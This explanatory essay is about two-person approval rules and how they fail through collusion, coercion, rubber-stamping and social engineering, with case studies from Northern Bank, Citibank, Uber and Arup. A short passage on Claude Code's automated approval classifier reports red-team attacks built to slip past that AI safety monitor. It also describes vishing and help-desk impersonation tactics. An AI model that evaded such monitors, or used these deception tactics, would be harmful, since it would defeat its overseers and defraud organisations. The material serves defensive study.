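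*Random assignment* goes further by changing the approver for every request. Suppose 5% of approvers would go along with a theft, and a dishonest engineer knows which ones. If the engineer can choose among twenty colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 – 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If software picks the approver at random, the chance that the approver is willing is 5%.

Random assignment loses its benefit if the engineer can keep drawing approvers. Someone who withdraws a request and resubmits it ten times has a 40% chance of getting a willing approver at least once. The software should therefore keep the same approver for a resubmitted request and flag people who withdraw many requests. It should also lock a request's contents before drawing a name. Otherwise the engineer can submit harmless requests until an accomplice is drawn, then edit the one assigned to the accomplice. Small teams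 are harder to protect. If only three people understand the code, choosing randomly among them offers little protection, and choosing from the whole company produces approvers who can't judge the request.

*Separate reporting lines* help protect checkers from pressure by their superiors. A checker who reports to the maker may approve a bad request to protect a promotion, even without wanting a share of the money. In the ACFE survey, 19% of frauds happened mainly because someone overrode existing controls. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. A checker in another department has less to fear, unless the request comes from an executive in charge of both.

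Pay matters as well as rank. If the maker and the checker both earn a bonus when a deal closes, they have the same incentive as the dice players who profited together. The flat-pay results suggest that removing one person's stake would help even if the other keeps theirs. The checker's stake is usually easier to remove, because the company can pay the checker for careful work whether or not the deal closes.

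*Rewards for reporting an approach* should make it dangerous to recruit an accomplice. If each colleague has a 30% chance of reporting the approach, a thief who needs one accomplice gets through recruiting 70% of the time, and a thief who needs four gets through 24% of the time. A larger quorum does help here. But thieves approach friends rather than random colleagues, and they begin with hints that they can pass off as jokes, so the true chance of a report is probably lower.

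The evidence for rewarding whistleblowers is thin. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees, which is a good reason to make reporting easy. But organisations that paid whistleblowers had a median loss of $100,000, against $108,000 for those that didn't, the smallest difference for any of the 18 controls in the survey, although their frauds came to light four months sooner. The size of the reward may matter, since a few thousand dollars is little help when the asset is worth hundreds of millions and the thief can offer a share of it.

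Once a conspiracy has begun, a promise of leniency may do more than a cash reward to get a member to confess. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. An employer can offer something similar to an approver who has already agreed to collude and regrets it, though only prosecutors can promise immunity from prosecution.

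Asking approvers to sign an honesty oath is cheaper than any of these measures. Zickfeld and colleagues found that oaths reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. When participants were also committed to a partner, the reduction was only about 5%, and the data were consistent with no effect. An oath is worth having if it costs nothing, but it is not a reliable way to stop two friends from colluding.

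### The Northern Bank robbery

These measures do little for an honest approver whose family is in danger. On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two officials at the Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast. They held one man's family at home and took the other man's wife to a place he did not know. They told both officials to go to work as usual on Monday.

The officials did as they were told, and between them they had the access needed to take cash out of the vault. Late in the day, one of them walked out with about £1 million in a sports bag and handed it over in the street, apparently as a test. Nobody stopped him, and a van then came to the bank twice to collect the rest. The gang took about £26.5 million in all, and the hostages survived.

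Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement. Prosecutors later charged one of the two officials with taking part, but they abandoned the case during his trial in 2008 and the court acquitted him. His case suggests that coerced approvals are hard to distinguish from collusion. The bank's records would look much the same either way, because the right person used the right access during a normal shift.

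The gang needed two officials, so it took hostages from two households. This was harder than robbing one manager, but well within the reach of an organised group. The gang also knew where both men lived and when they would be working together.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

Someone who holds cryptocurrency may be able to transfer a large sum from home, and no bank can reverse the transfer. In January 2025, kidnappers in central France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, and his partner. They cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from a business associate. Police freed both within about two days. Part of the ransom had already been paid, but the authorities froze most of that money.

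That May, kidnappers in Paris took the father of a man who had made his money in cryptocurrency, and cut off one of the father's fingers before police rescued him. Less than two weeks later, masked men tried to drag the daughter of a cryptocurrency exchange's chief executive into a van, along with her small child. She and her husband resisted until passers-by helped drive the men off.

The kidnappers wanted someone else to pay, so their captives did not need to hold any keys. A quorum is weak protection against this kind of extortion, because colleagues may willingly sign a transfer to save a life. A company therefore has to decide in advance whether its approvers may release funds for a ransom and who will deal with the police, since people who have just received a video of a colleague's injury are in no state to make those decisions.

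### What protects an approver from force?

A larger quorum forces an attacker to control more people at once. A gang that must coerce three key holders in three homes needs more members and vehicles than a gang that must coerce one. This protection weakens when the holders gather, for instance at a company retreat, or when two of them live together. The attacker can also coerce only the requester. A frightened finance director can send a plausible request, and four honest colleagues may approve it from their desks if none of them checks it.

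Distance between approvers also makes them harder to force. One armed group can overpower two people in the same room, but needs a second team if the other approver is in another city. But an approver who sees only a green tick on a screen can't notice the shaking hands or the stranger waiting outside that a colleague across the table might. A short video call before a large transfer would reveal some of these signs, although a kidnapper can stand behind the camera and people can act calm when they have to.

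*Secrecy about who approves* leaves an attacker without a target. Random assignment also helps, since an attacker cannot seize the right approver before the system has chosen one. But such secrets rarely last, because colleagues know who approves what, job titles appear online, and addresses leak. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' details, including home addresses. Collusion by a few low-paid workers had made it easier to find people to coerce. Secrecy can also endanger people who have no authority, because a kidnapper may not believe that they have none. Some organisations, including the one that manages the internet's root key, name their key holders publicly instead.

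*Delays* between approval and execution, which software can enforce with a time lock, force an attacker to keep control for longer. A week's delay would have outlasted the Belfast gang's hostage-taking, which lasted about a day, and both French kidnappings, which police ended within about two or three days. But New York prosecutors alleged in 2025 that two men, who denied it, had held an Italian visitor in a Manhattan townhouse for almost three weeks to get access to his bitcoin. A delay also prolongs the captivity, and it protects the money only if somebody outside the attacker's control notices the pending transfer and can cancel it.

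A delay or a quorum deters kidnappers only if they know about it beforehand. An attacker who learns about a seven-day delay after taking a hostage has a reason to become more violent. It therefore makes sense to publicise the rule but keep the approvers' names private.

*Duress signals* let a coerced person raise an alarm while appearing to comply. A common design gives each approver a second PIN that seems to work normally but also alerts a security team. Some cryptocurrency wallets instead use the second PIN to open a decoy account with a small balance. The decoy is less useful to a well-known holder, because balances on most blockchains are public and an attacker may already know roughly how much to expect.

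Requiring more approvers makes it more likely that at least one will send a duress signal if they are all coerced. If each has a 30% chance of sending one, the chance that at least one does is 51% with two approvers and 76% with four. These figures assume that approvers decide independently, but people facing the same threat may not.

The approver also has to be willing to use a duress code. A gang that knows about duress codes can threaten to kill the hostages if anything goes wrong, and the approver can't know how the security team will respond. In Belfast, an alarm at the bank would not have told the police where the gang was holding the official's wife. Staff are more likely to use a signal if they have practised with it and know that the first response will be quiet. The transfer might appear to go through, or stall with an error message, while the police look for the hostages. The organisation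 needs to produce the same error message on ordinary days too, or it will reveal that the approver has sent a signal.

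## Why do honest approvers approve without looking?

An approver who is neither corrupt nor under threat can still let a bad request through by approving it unread, a habit called rubber-stamping. It has four main causes, which need different remedies. Some approvers get more requests than they can examine. Others see bad requests so rarely that they stop expecting one. Some assume that the other person has checked, and some have doubts but find it awkward to refuse a colleague.

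### Too many requests

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that comes from handling many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Some of the best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which an AI agent writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the tool used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. This is not a two-person rule, because only one human is involved, but the user still acts as a checker who reads a request they did not write and decides whether to allow it.

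Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve without looking, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

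Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have been less careful to begin with. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Having no project of their own to lose probably made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check.

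Users' settings provide less artificial evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Most approvers in a company can't switch off the approval rule, but they can approve requests without reading them.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work. Many of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people who approve almost every command will object to a request that describes the work in words and involves a choice they care about.

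Code review, in which a colleague must approve a software change before it joins the main code, is probably the most common two-person rule in technology companies. AI agents are adding to reviewers' load. Anthropic found that, among business customers who had adopted Claude Code's automated checks, users of the feature submitted about 25% more changes, though they may have been more productive anyway. If a team submits 25% more changes and spends the same hours reviewing them, each change gets 20% less time. The robotics company Nuro runs agents overnight so that finished changes are ready for review in the morning. The engineer who submits such a change may not have read it closely, so a reviewer who skims it may be the first person to check it. The approval record shows that the reviewer clicked a button, but not how long they spent reading.

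### Bad requests are rare

An approver with plenty of time may still miss a bad request if nearly all the requests are good. Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which people look for a target in a series of images. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with skin lesions, driving hazards and baggage X-rays.

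Expertise does not prevent the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Both groups look for things that are very rare. A radiologist who screens 1,000 North American women for breast cancer can expect three or four cases, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

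One likely cause is that attention drifts when nothing happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling approvers to be more careful won't achieve much, because people seldom decide to let their minds wander.

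The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried. Making people respond more slowly, mixing in other targets that were common, and having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets. The only remedy that did was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and searchers learned how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms. Organisations that send their approvers seeded requests, which are deliberately bad, are using a similar idea.

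Checking a payment differs from searching a picture because the approver can compare the account number with one on file. The effect should be weaker for a clear comparison like that than for a general search for anything suspicious. But malicious requests in most organisations are probably much rarer than the 1% in Wolfe's experiment.

### Trusting the other nurse

The best-measured two-person rule is in hospitals. Many require two nurses to check a drug, at least a high-risk one, before one of them gives it to a patient. The rule is meant to catch mistakes rather than theft, but studies of it count errors directly, including those nobody noticed at the time.

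Two nurses make an *independent* check when each reads the prescription, works out the dose and examines the syringe without knowing what the other found. In a *joint* check, which researchers call "primed", one nurse tells the other what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The second nurse now expects to see 5 units and may miss a wrong dose, because people tend to see what they expect.

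Many nurses don't regard checking together as a defect. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three quarters of practitioners preferred it and only a quarter considered independence essential.

Douglass and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. They assigned each pair to a single or a double check and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, against 9% for single checks, and the wrong vial 100% of the time, against 54%. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. The comparison is imperfect because the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the rule.

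The benefit was much harder to find on real wards. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts.

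Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did one for 36 (1%), a joint check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. An audit of signatures alone would have found excellent compliance. Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

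A researcher who watched medication rounds on children's wards for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* judged the nurses' joint checks to be "performative at best". One nurse explained that the dose had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but an error missed on Wednesday can go unnoticed until Friday as a result. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking.

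The Sydney study could not show whether independent checks work, because the nurses rarely did them. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) therefore required nurses to do them in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*. In 41 simulations, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs with planted errors, using single checks and independent double checks in random order.

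| Errors found | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Douglass, wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Douglass, wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| 2026 trial, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Independence helped, but less than expected. If one nurse misses 33.7% of errors, two nurses whose misses were unrelated would both miss only about 11% and so find 89%, but the pairs found 77.7%. Part of this shortfall would exist even with perfect diligence, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. But the trial also found social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Nurses in the first five years of their careers found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Sagan feared the same diffusion of responsibility, or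 "social shirking", among nuclear guards.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, uses these results to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She says nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. This figure evidently describes each nurse's own performance, because the two checks together found more errors than one. Her argument about time is stronger. In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. She also cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, in which an American children's intensive-care unit dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 patients.

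The wider literature is weak. Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies but rated only three as good. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. They counted Douglass's simulation as finding no link, while ISMP cites it as evidence in favour of double checks. Both readings are defensible because the wrong-dose result was not statistically significant and the wrong-vial result was borderline.

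Independent checks have worked better in pharmacies. Two studies that ISMP cites found that they caught 95% of errors there, and in one of the studies neither workload nor time on shift made a difference. ISMP calculates that a second check this effective could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. That is too optimistic for a ward where nurses keep getting interrupted and check together, but it may be realistic where checking is someone's main job and they have a quiet place to do it.

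### Three approvals for Citibank's $900 million mistake

In August 2020, three people approved a transfer that accidentally sent almost $900 million of Citibank's own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank administered a large loan for Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day it meant to pay them $7.8 million in interest.

Judge Park's concurring opinion in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022) explains how a payment error happened at Citibank. A few lenders were moving into a new loan. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's payment software, was to treat the whole loan as repaid, send out the interest, and divert the principal to an internal "wash account". To divert it, an employee of a contractor in India had to tick three boxes labelled "FRONT", "FUND" and "PRINCIPAL", but ticked only "PRINCIPAL". Two supervisors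 had to verify the transaction, and neither noticed the mistake.

The trial court found that all three believed the one box was enough. Flexcube also warned that money would leave the bank, without stating the amount. The staff intended to send out the interest, so the warning gave them no reason to stop.

The approvers may have looked at the screen carefully. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as misreading a confusing label. A second person seldom makes the same slip but can easily misread the same label. The mistake over the boxes was a common-cause failure, so a fourth approver would probably have made it too.

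Citibank had the correct figures. It sent each lender a statement that listed only the interest due, along with a payment more than 100 times larger. The approvers would have had a better chance of catching the mistake by checking how much money was about to leave the bank than by checking whether the boxes looked right.

Citibank took more than two years to recover the money. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. A court sided with them in February 2021, an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, and Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by that December, Law360 reported.

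### The cost of objecting

An approver who notices something odd still has to say so. ISMP lists deference among the common reasons that checks fail, where one person feels unable to question a senior colleague or the colleague easily talks them out of a suspicion. In Douglass's simulation, some second nurses reassured a first nurse who had voiced a concern, or hurried them along. There is little evidence on how often this happens, since doubts that nobody voices go unrecorded. The Claude Code figures show that rubber-stamping doesn't require awkwardness, because people approve nearly everything even though refusing a machine offends nobody.

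When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very good approver queries are honest. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and an approver queries 95% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, the approver will query 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 1 query in 106 concerns a malicious request.

Someone who handles 50 requests a day will raise about 126 queries in a working year, roughly one every other day. On average, just over one of them will be right, and in about three years out of ten none will be. Each of the others delays a colleague who had a good reason for the request. After a year of this, most people would start to query only the most glaring cases. They would raise fewer wrong queries, but they would also catch less than 95% of the bad requests.

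Ordinary performance measures make this worse. Over the million requests, the careful approver raises 9,999 needless queries and misses 5 attacks, a total of 10,004 mistakes. Someone who approves everything makes 100 mistakes, all of them missed attacks. A manager who judged approvers by their error rate, or by the complaints they caused, would rate the rubber-stamper a hundred times better.

The organisation should consider these queries worthwhile. If a needless query takes ten minutes to resolve, 105 of them take less than 18 hours, which is little work to stop a $400,000 theft. But the approver and the delayed colleagues lose that time, and they may never see the benefit.

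### Which designs help?

An organisation can increase the share of approvers' queries that are right by sending them fewer honest requests, or by giving them better information so that fewer honest requests look suspicious. The approver's catch rate is 95% throughout the table.

| Change | Queries per million requests | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,094 | 1 in 106 |
| Software approves 90% of the honest requests | 1,095 | 1 in 12 |
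| Approver wrongly queries 0.1% instead of 1% | 1,095 | 1 in 12 |
| Both | 195 | 1 in 2 |

Approvers whose objections are right half the time have much less reason to stay silent. Even then, only about 1 in 1,000 of the requests they see would be malicious, so they would still tend to miss malicious requests because they are rare.

The simplest change is to ask for fewer approvals. ISMP, which supports double checks, recommends them only for the tasks where an error would do most harm, and argues that a few well-placed checks work better than many. The Sydney nurses offer some support for this. Where a double check was optional, they did one for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, perhaps because they asked for help when they had a real doubt. Optional checks don't stop theft, however, because a thief will not ask for one. An organisation that drops the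 second approval for small payments also has to add up each person's payments over time, to catch large payments split into small ones.

*Automatic handling of routine requests* goes further. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block the action. Its input includes the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

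The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of dangerous ones in a sample of 52. Anthropic said the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few people do. In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%.

That experiment also shows how little an inattentive human adds to an automated check. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

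Automation can also fail, because a determined attacker can study a fixed filter and look for requests it lets through. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacks designed to beat the classifier got past it 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automating routine approvals is worthwhile mainly if approvers spend the time saved on the remaining requests.

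Requiring a written reason from each approver addresses diffusion of responsibility, because each person has to do something the other can't do for them. The hospital studies did not test written reasons, but a simulation of nurses' checklists suggests that specific prompts would work better than general ones. According to ISMP, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity. If approvers can fill in a "reason for approval" box with "looks fine", the box is no better than the general checklist.

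A better form requires the approver to look up a fact. Citibank could have required each supervisor to work out from Revlon's loan records the total that should leave the bank, and to enter it without seeing the employee's figure. Flexcube could then have blocked any transfer that did not match. For a code change, a reviewer could describe what the change does before reading the author's summary. These checks take several minutes per request, so they are practical only after the organisation has cut the number of requests.

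In many systems, approving a request takes one click, while refusing it takes an explanation and perhaps an argument. The form should instead ask for a reason when someone approves and make it easy to raise a query. A standard question, such as "Which contract is this for?", lets an approver query a request without accusing anybody. If the software also sends that question about some ordinary requests at random, a colleague who receives it has no reason to take offence.

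## How do attackers trick approvers through phone prompts and help desks?

An outsider who can't recruit or threaten an approver may still be able to deceive one. The attacker can take over the approver's account and give the approval from it, or persuade the real approver to consent to a false request. Better login security can prevent a takeover, but it can't stop a real approver from logging in and approving a fraudulent request.

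### What a phone prompt shows

Many companies protect accounts with a password and a push notification. When someone enters the right password, the login system sends a prompt to the account owner's phone, which the owner can accept or refuse. The prompt may name the service and a rough location, but it can't show who typed the password, so the owner has to remember whether they just tried to log in. That is easy at a desk but harder for someone who is half asleep or used to programs that log in again in the background.

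In a push fatigue attack, someone who already has the password logs in repeatedly, and each attempt sends the user another prompt. Refusals do little to hinder the attacker, who needs only one acceptance. If a user had a 1% chance of accepting each prompt, by mistake or to stop the phone buzzing, the chance of at least one acceptance in 100 prompts would be 63%. Real people are less predictable, since some get tired and others realise what is happening and call IT.

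An attacker got into the ride-hailing company Uber this way in September 2022. Uber's *Security update* (2022) explains that malware on a contractor's own device had exposed the contractor's Uber password, which the attacker probably bought from other criminals. The attacker tried repeatedly to log in and was kept out until the contractor accepted one of the prompts.

According to the security firm HALOCK, the attacker said he had texted an Uber employee, posing as corporate IT, and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. Uber mentioned no such message and gave a different explanation of how he got the password. If he did send the message, it may also have helped to get the prompt accepted, because it would have given the contractor an innocent explanation for all the login requests.

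The attacker used the contractor's account to reach several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions on a number of Uber's internal tools. Uber did not say whether any of those tools required a second approval. But an attacker who can move from one employee's account to several others may soon control the accounts of two approvers.

### Callers who pose as IT staff

Attackers can get a prompt accepted on the first attempt by phoning the target. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an extortion group did this at companies that use Microsoft 365 and the login service Okta. Hired callers rang employees, often on their personal mobiles, and claimed to be from the company's IT department. They told the employees to set up a new login method and gave them the address of a page that looked like the company's own.

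When the employee typed a password into the fake page, the attacker immediately entered it on the real one, which sent a prompt or code to the employee's phone. The employee was expecting one as part of the setup, so they accepted the prompt or passed on the code. Once inside, the attacker registered their own device to approve future logins. The callers often said the company was moving to passkeys, which are among the best defences against this attack.

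Google's researchers judged in May that the group had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. Security Affairs' *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* reports that bitcoin wallets linked to BlackFile received about $10.7 million between January and May. The group then dropped the BlackFile name but kept operating. SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (2026) reports that it targeted private equity firms, law firms and financial companies in June and July, although none of the firms named had confirmed a breach.

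Other groups use similar methods. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) reports that Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that such attacks accelerated sharply around August. Healthcare overtook finance as the most targeted industry in September, and attackers sometimes returned to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt. The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reported that in November Okta linked one active group to a new site for leaking stolen data.

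A hacker breached the Dutch telecoms company Odido by phoning a customer support agent and using a fake login page, exposing the personal information of more than six million people (Whittaker, 2026). Dutch police have since released a reconstruction with the hacker's real voice, hoping somebody will recognise it. Whittaker says the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, though it may help less skilled ones.

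The success rate of the calls is hard to estimate because companies that investigate them usually report targets and victims rather than calls. Two Help Net Security articles describe such calls but don't give a usable rate. In August 2026, attackers phoned several employees of the security company ReliaQuest, and one entered a password and accepted the prompt (*ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*). In a different campaign, run over Microsoft Teams, many calls went unanswered or lasted only seconds, while successful ones often took 10 to 15 minutes (*Vishing campaign abuses Microsoft Teams to give attackers a foothold*).

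A low success rate per call may be enough when many people can approve. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of falling for a call. An attacker who needs two particular approvers succeeds 0.25% of the time. If any two of twenty approvers are enough, an attacker who calls them all succeeds 26% of the time, about a hundred times as often. This assumes that nobody warns the others. A company can improve its odds considerably by making suspicious calls easy to report and suspending sensitive approvals after a report.

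### Resetting an account through the help desk

The attacker can also call the help desk and pretend to be the approver, a form of pretexting. Help desks exist partly to restore access for people who have lost a password or phone, so a caller who has neither does not seem unusual.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk, over a 2023 intrusion. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Clorox says agents were supposed to send callers to a verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for their manager's name and their username. Clorox alleges that an agent instead reset two passwords for the attacker without asking anything. CPO Magazine reports that Clorox also alleges the attacker called three times over two days and claimed to be "on an old phone" when the second factor didn't work. The help desk also reset second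 factors for Okta and Microsoft logins, according to SecurityWeek's report on the complaint.

Cognizant denies responsibility and told reporters that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed (Carrier Management, 2025). If the partial transcripts in the lawsuit are accurate, the agents did no real checking. Asking for a username and a manager's name would have been a weak check anyway, because many colleagues know both. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) tells help desks to reject callers who offer only an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name, since attackers already have such details from earlier breaches.

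In April 2025, attackers impersonated an employee of the British retailer Co-op and got the employee's account reset by correctly answering several security questions, Co-op's digital chief, Rob Elsey, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee. They began to misuse the account about an hour later. Co-op's systems detected the misuse within minutes and its staff prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, but the attackers still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

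Eight days earlier, attackers had broken into Marks and Spencer's systems. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the company's chairman, Archie Norman, called the method "sophisticated impersonation" and said a third party was involved. He estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. An analysis from King's College London says the attackers seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. That would fit Norman's description, but he did not confirm it.

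The best-known help desk story is unconfirmed. In September 2023, an attack on the casino company MGM Resorts disrupted slot machines, reservations and room access, and cost the company an estimated $100 million, according to TechTarget's *MGM faces $100M loss from ransomware attack*. Fortune (2023) attributed it to Scattered Spider, which had attacked rival Caesars a few weeks before. In the popular account, the attackers got in with a ten-minute call to the help desk, but BTW Media points out that MGM's public filings don't confirm this. The story is plausible because Okta confirmed that MGM was one of many customers hit in a social engineering campaign. Co-op is the better example, though, because the company itself described the reset.

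### The fake meeting at Arup

In January 2024, attackers stole about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) from the engineering firm Arup without needing to take over an account. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but then joined a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Police said the employee was the only real person in the meeting, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024). The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reported.

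The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes the meeting as a pre-recorded video made from public footage, with no real interaction. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message.

Several senior people seemed to the employee to have agreed to the payments, but none had recorded an approval anywhere. If the payment system had required the finance chief to approve each transfer from the chief's own account, the attackers could not have supplied that approval with a video. Police and the press have not reported whether a second employee had to approve the transfers. If one did, the first employee could have vouched for the transfers to that person in good faith.

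Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test them with questions and to verify money requests by phone. A recording would fail the first two tests, but a live impostor with face-swapping software might pass them. Police had already arrested a gang suspected of using such software to apply for online loans in other people's names. Calling the finance chief on a number already in the company directory is a better check, because the fraudster supplies neither the face nor the number.

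### Which defences work?

| Defence | Repeated prompts | Caller with a fake login page | Help desk reset | Fake meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number matching | Mostly stops | No | No | No |
| Hardware keys, with no weaker login allowed | Stops | Stops | No | No |
| Call-back to a known number | No | Helps if the employee calls IT back | Mostly stops | Mostly stops |
| In-person reset | No | No | Stops nearly all | No |

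With *number matching*, the login page shows a short number that the user must enter on their phone. A user who gets an unexpected prompt has no number to enter, so they can't approve it by reflex. But an attacker who calls the user can read out the number, because it appears on the attacker's screen. The security vendor GajShield rates number matching above blind approval but still recommends moving to phishing-resistant methods for sensitive access.

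*Hardware keys* are much stronger because the user doesn't have to recognise the fake page. When someone registers a key with a website, the key creates a cryptographic credential tied to that site's address. At login, the browser gives the key the address of the page it is visiting, and the key signs only if that address matches the registered one. A copied page has a different address, so the employee has no valid signature to give away, however convincing the caller is. Passkeys work the same way but can be kept on a phone or laptop.

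In 2022 the internet company Cloudflare reported that three employees had entered their passwords on a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't get in without the hardware keys. This protection disappears if the company's real login page also accepts a code sent by text message as a backup, because the attacker will choose that option. Mandiant therefore recommends removing text messages, phone calls and push notifications as login methods.

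Attackers can also use passkeys to stay in an account they have already entered. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a kit that registers the attacker's own passkey, which still works after the victim changes the password. Anyone cleaning up after an intrusion also has to check the list of registered devices.

Restricting which computers can log in gives some protection if someone accepts an attacker's prompt. At ReliaQuest, the attacker briefly reached the employee's login dashboard, but device checks blocked access to internal applications, according to Health-ISAC's *Cyber Incidents TLP WHITE* (2026).

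Mandiant says help desk agents should never reset a caller's password without calling back on a known good number. This stops most impostors, though not one who has hijacked the employee's phone number or changed the number on file. Agents should also get approval from the employee's manager through a separate channel. That adds a second person, but a busy manager may approve the reset without reading the request. Requiring the manager to speak to the employee first would be safer.

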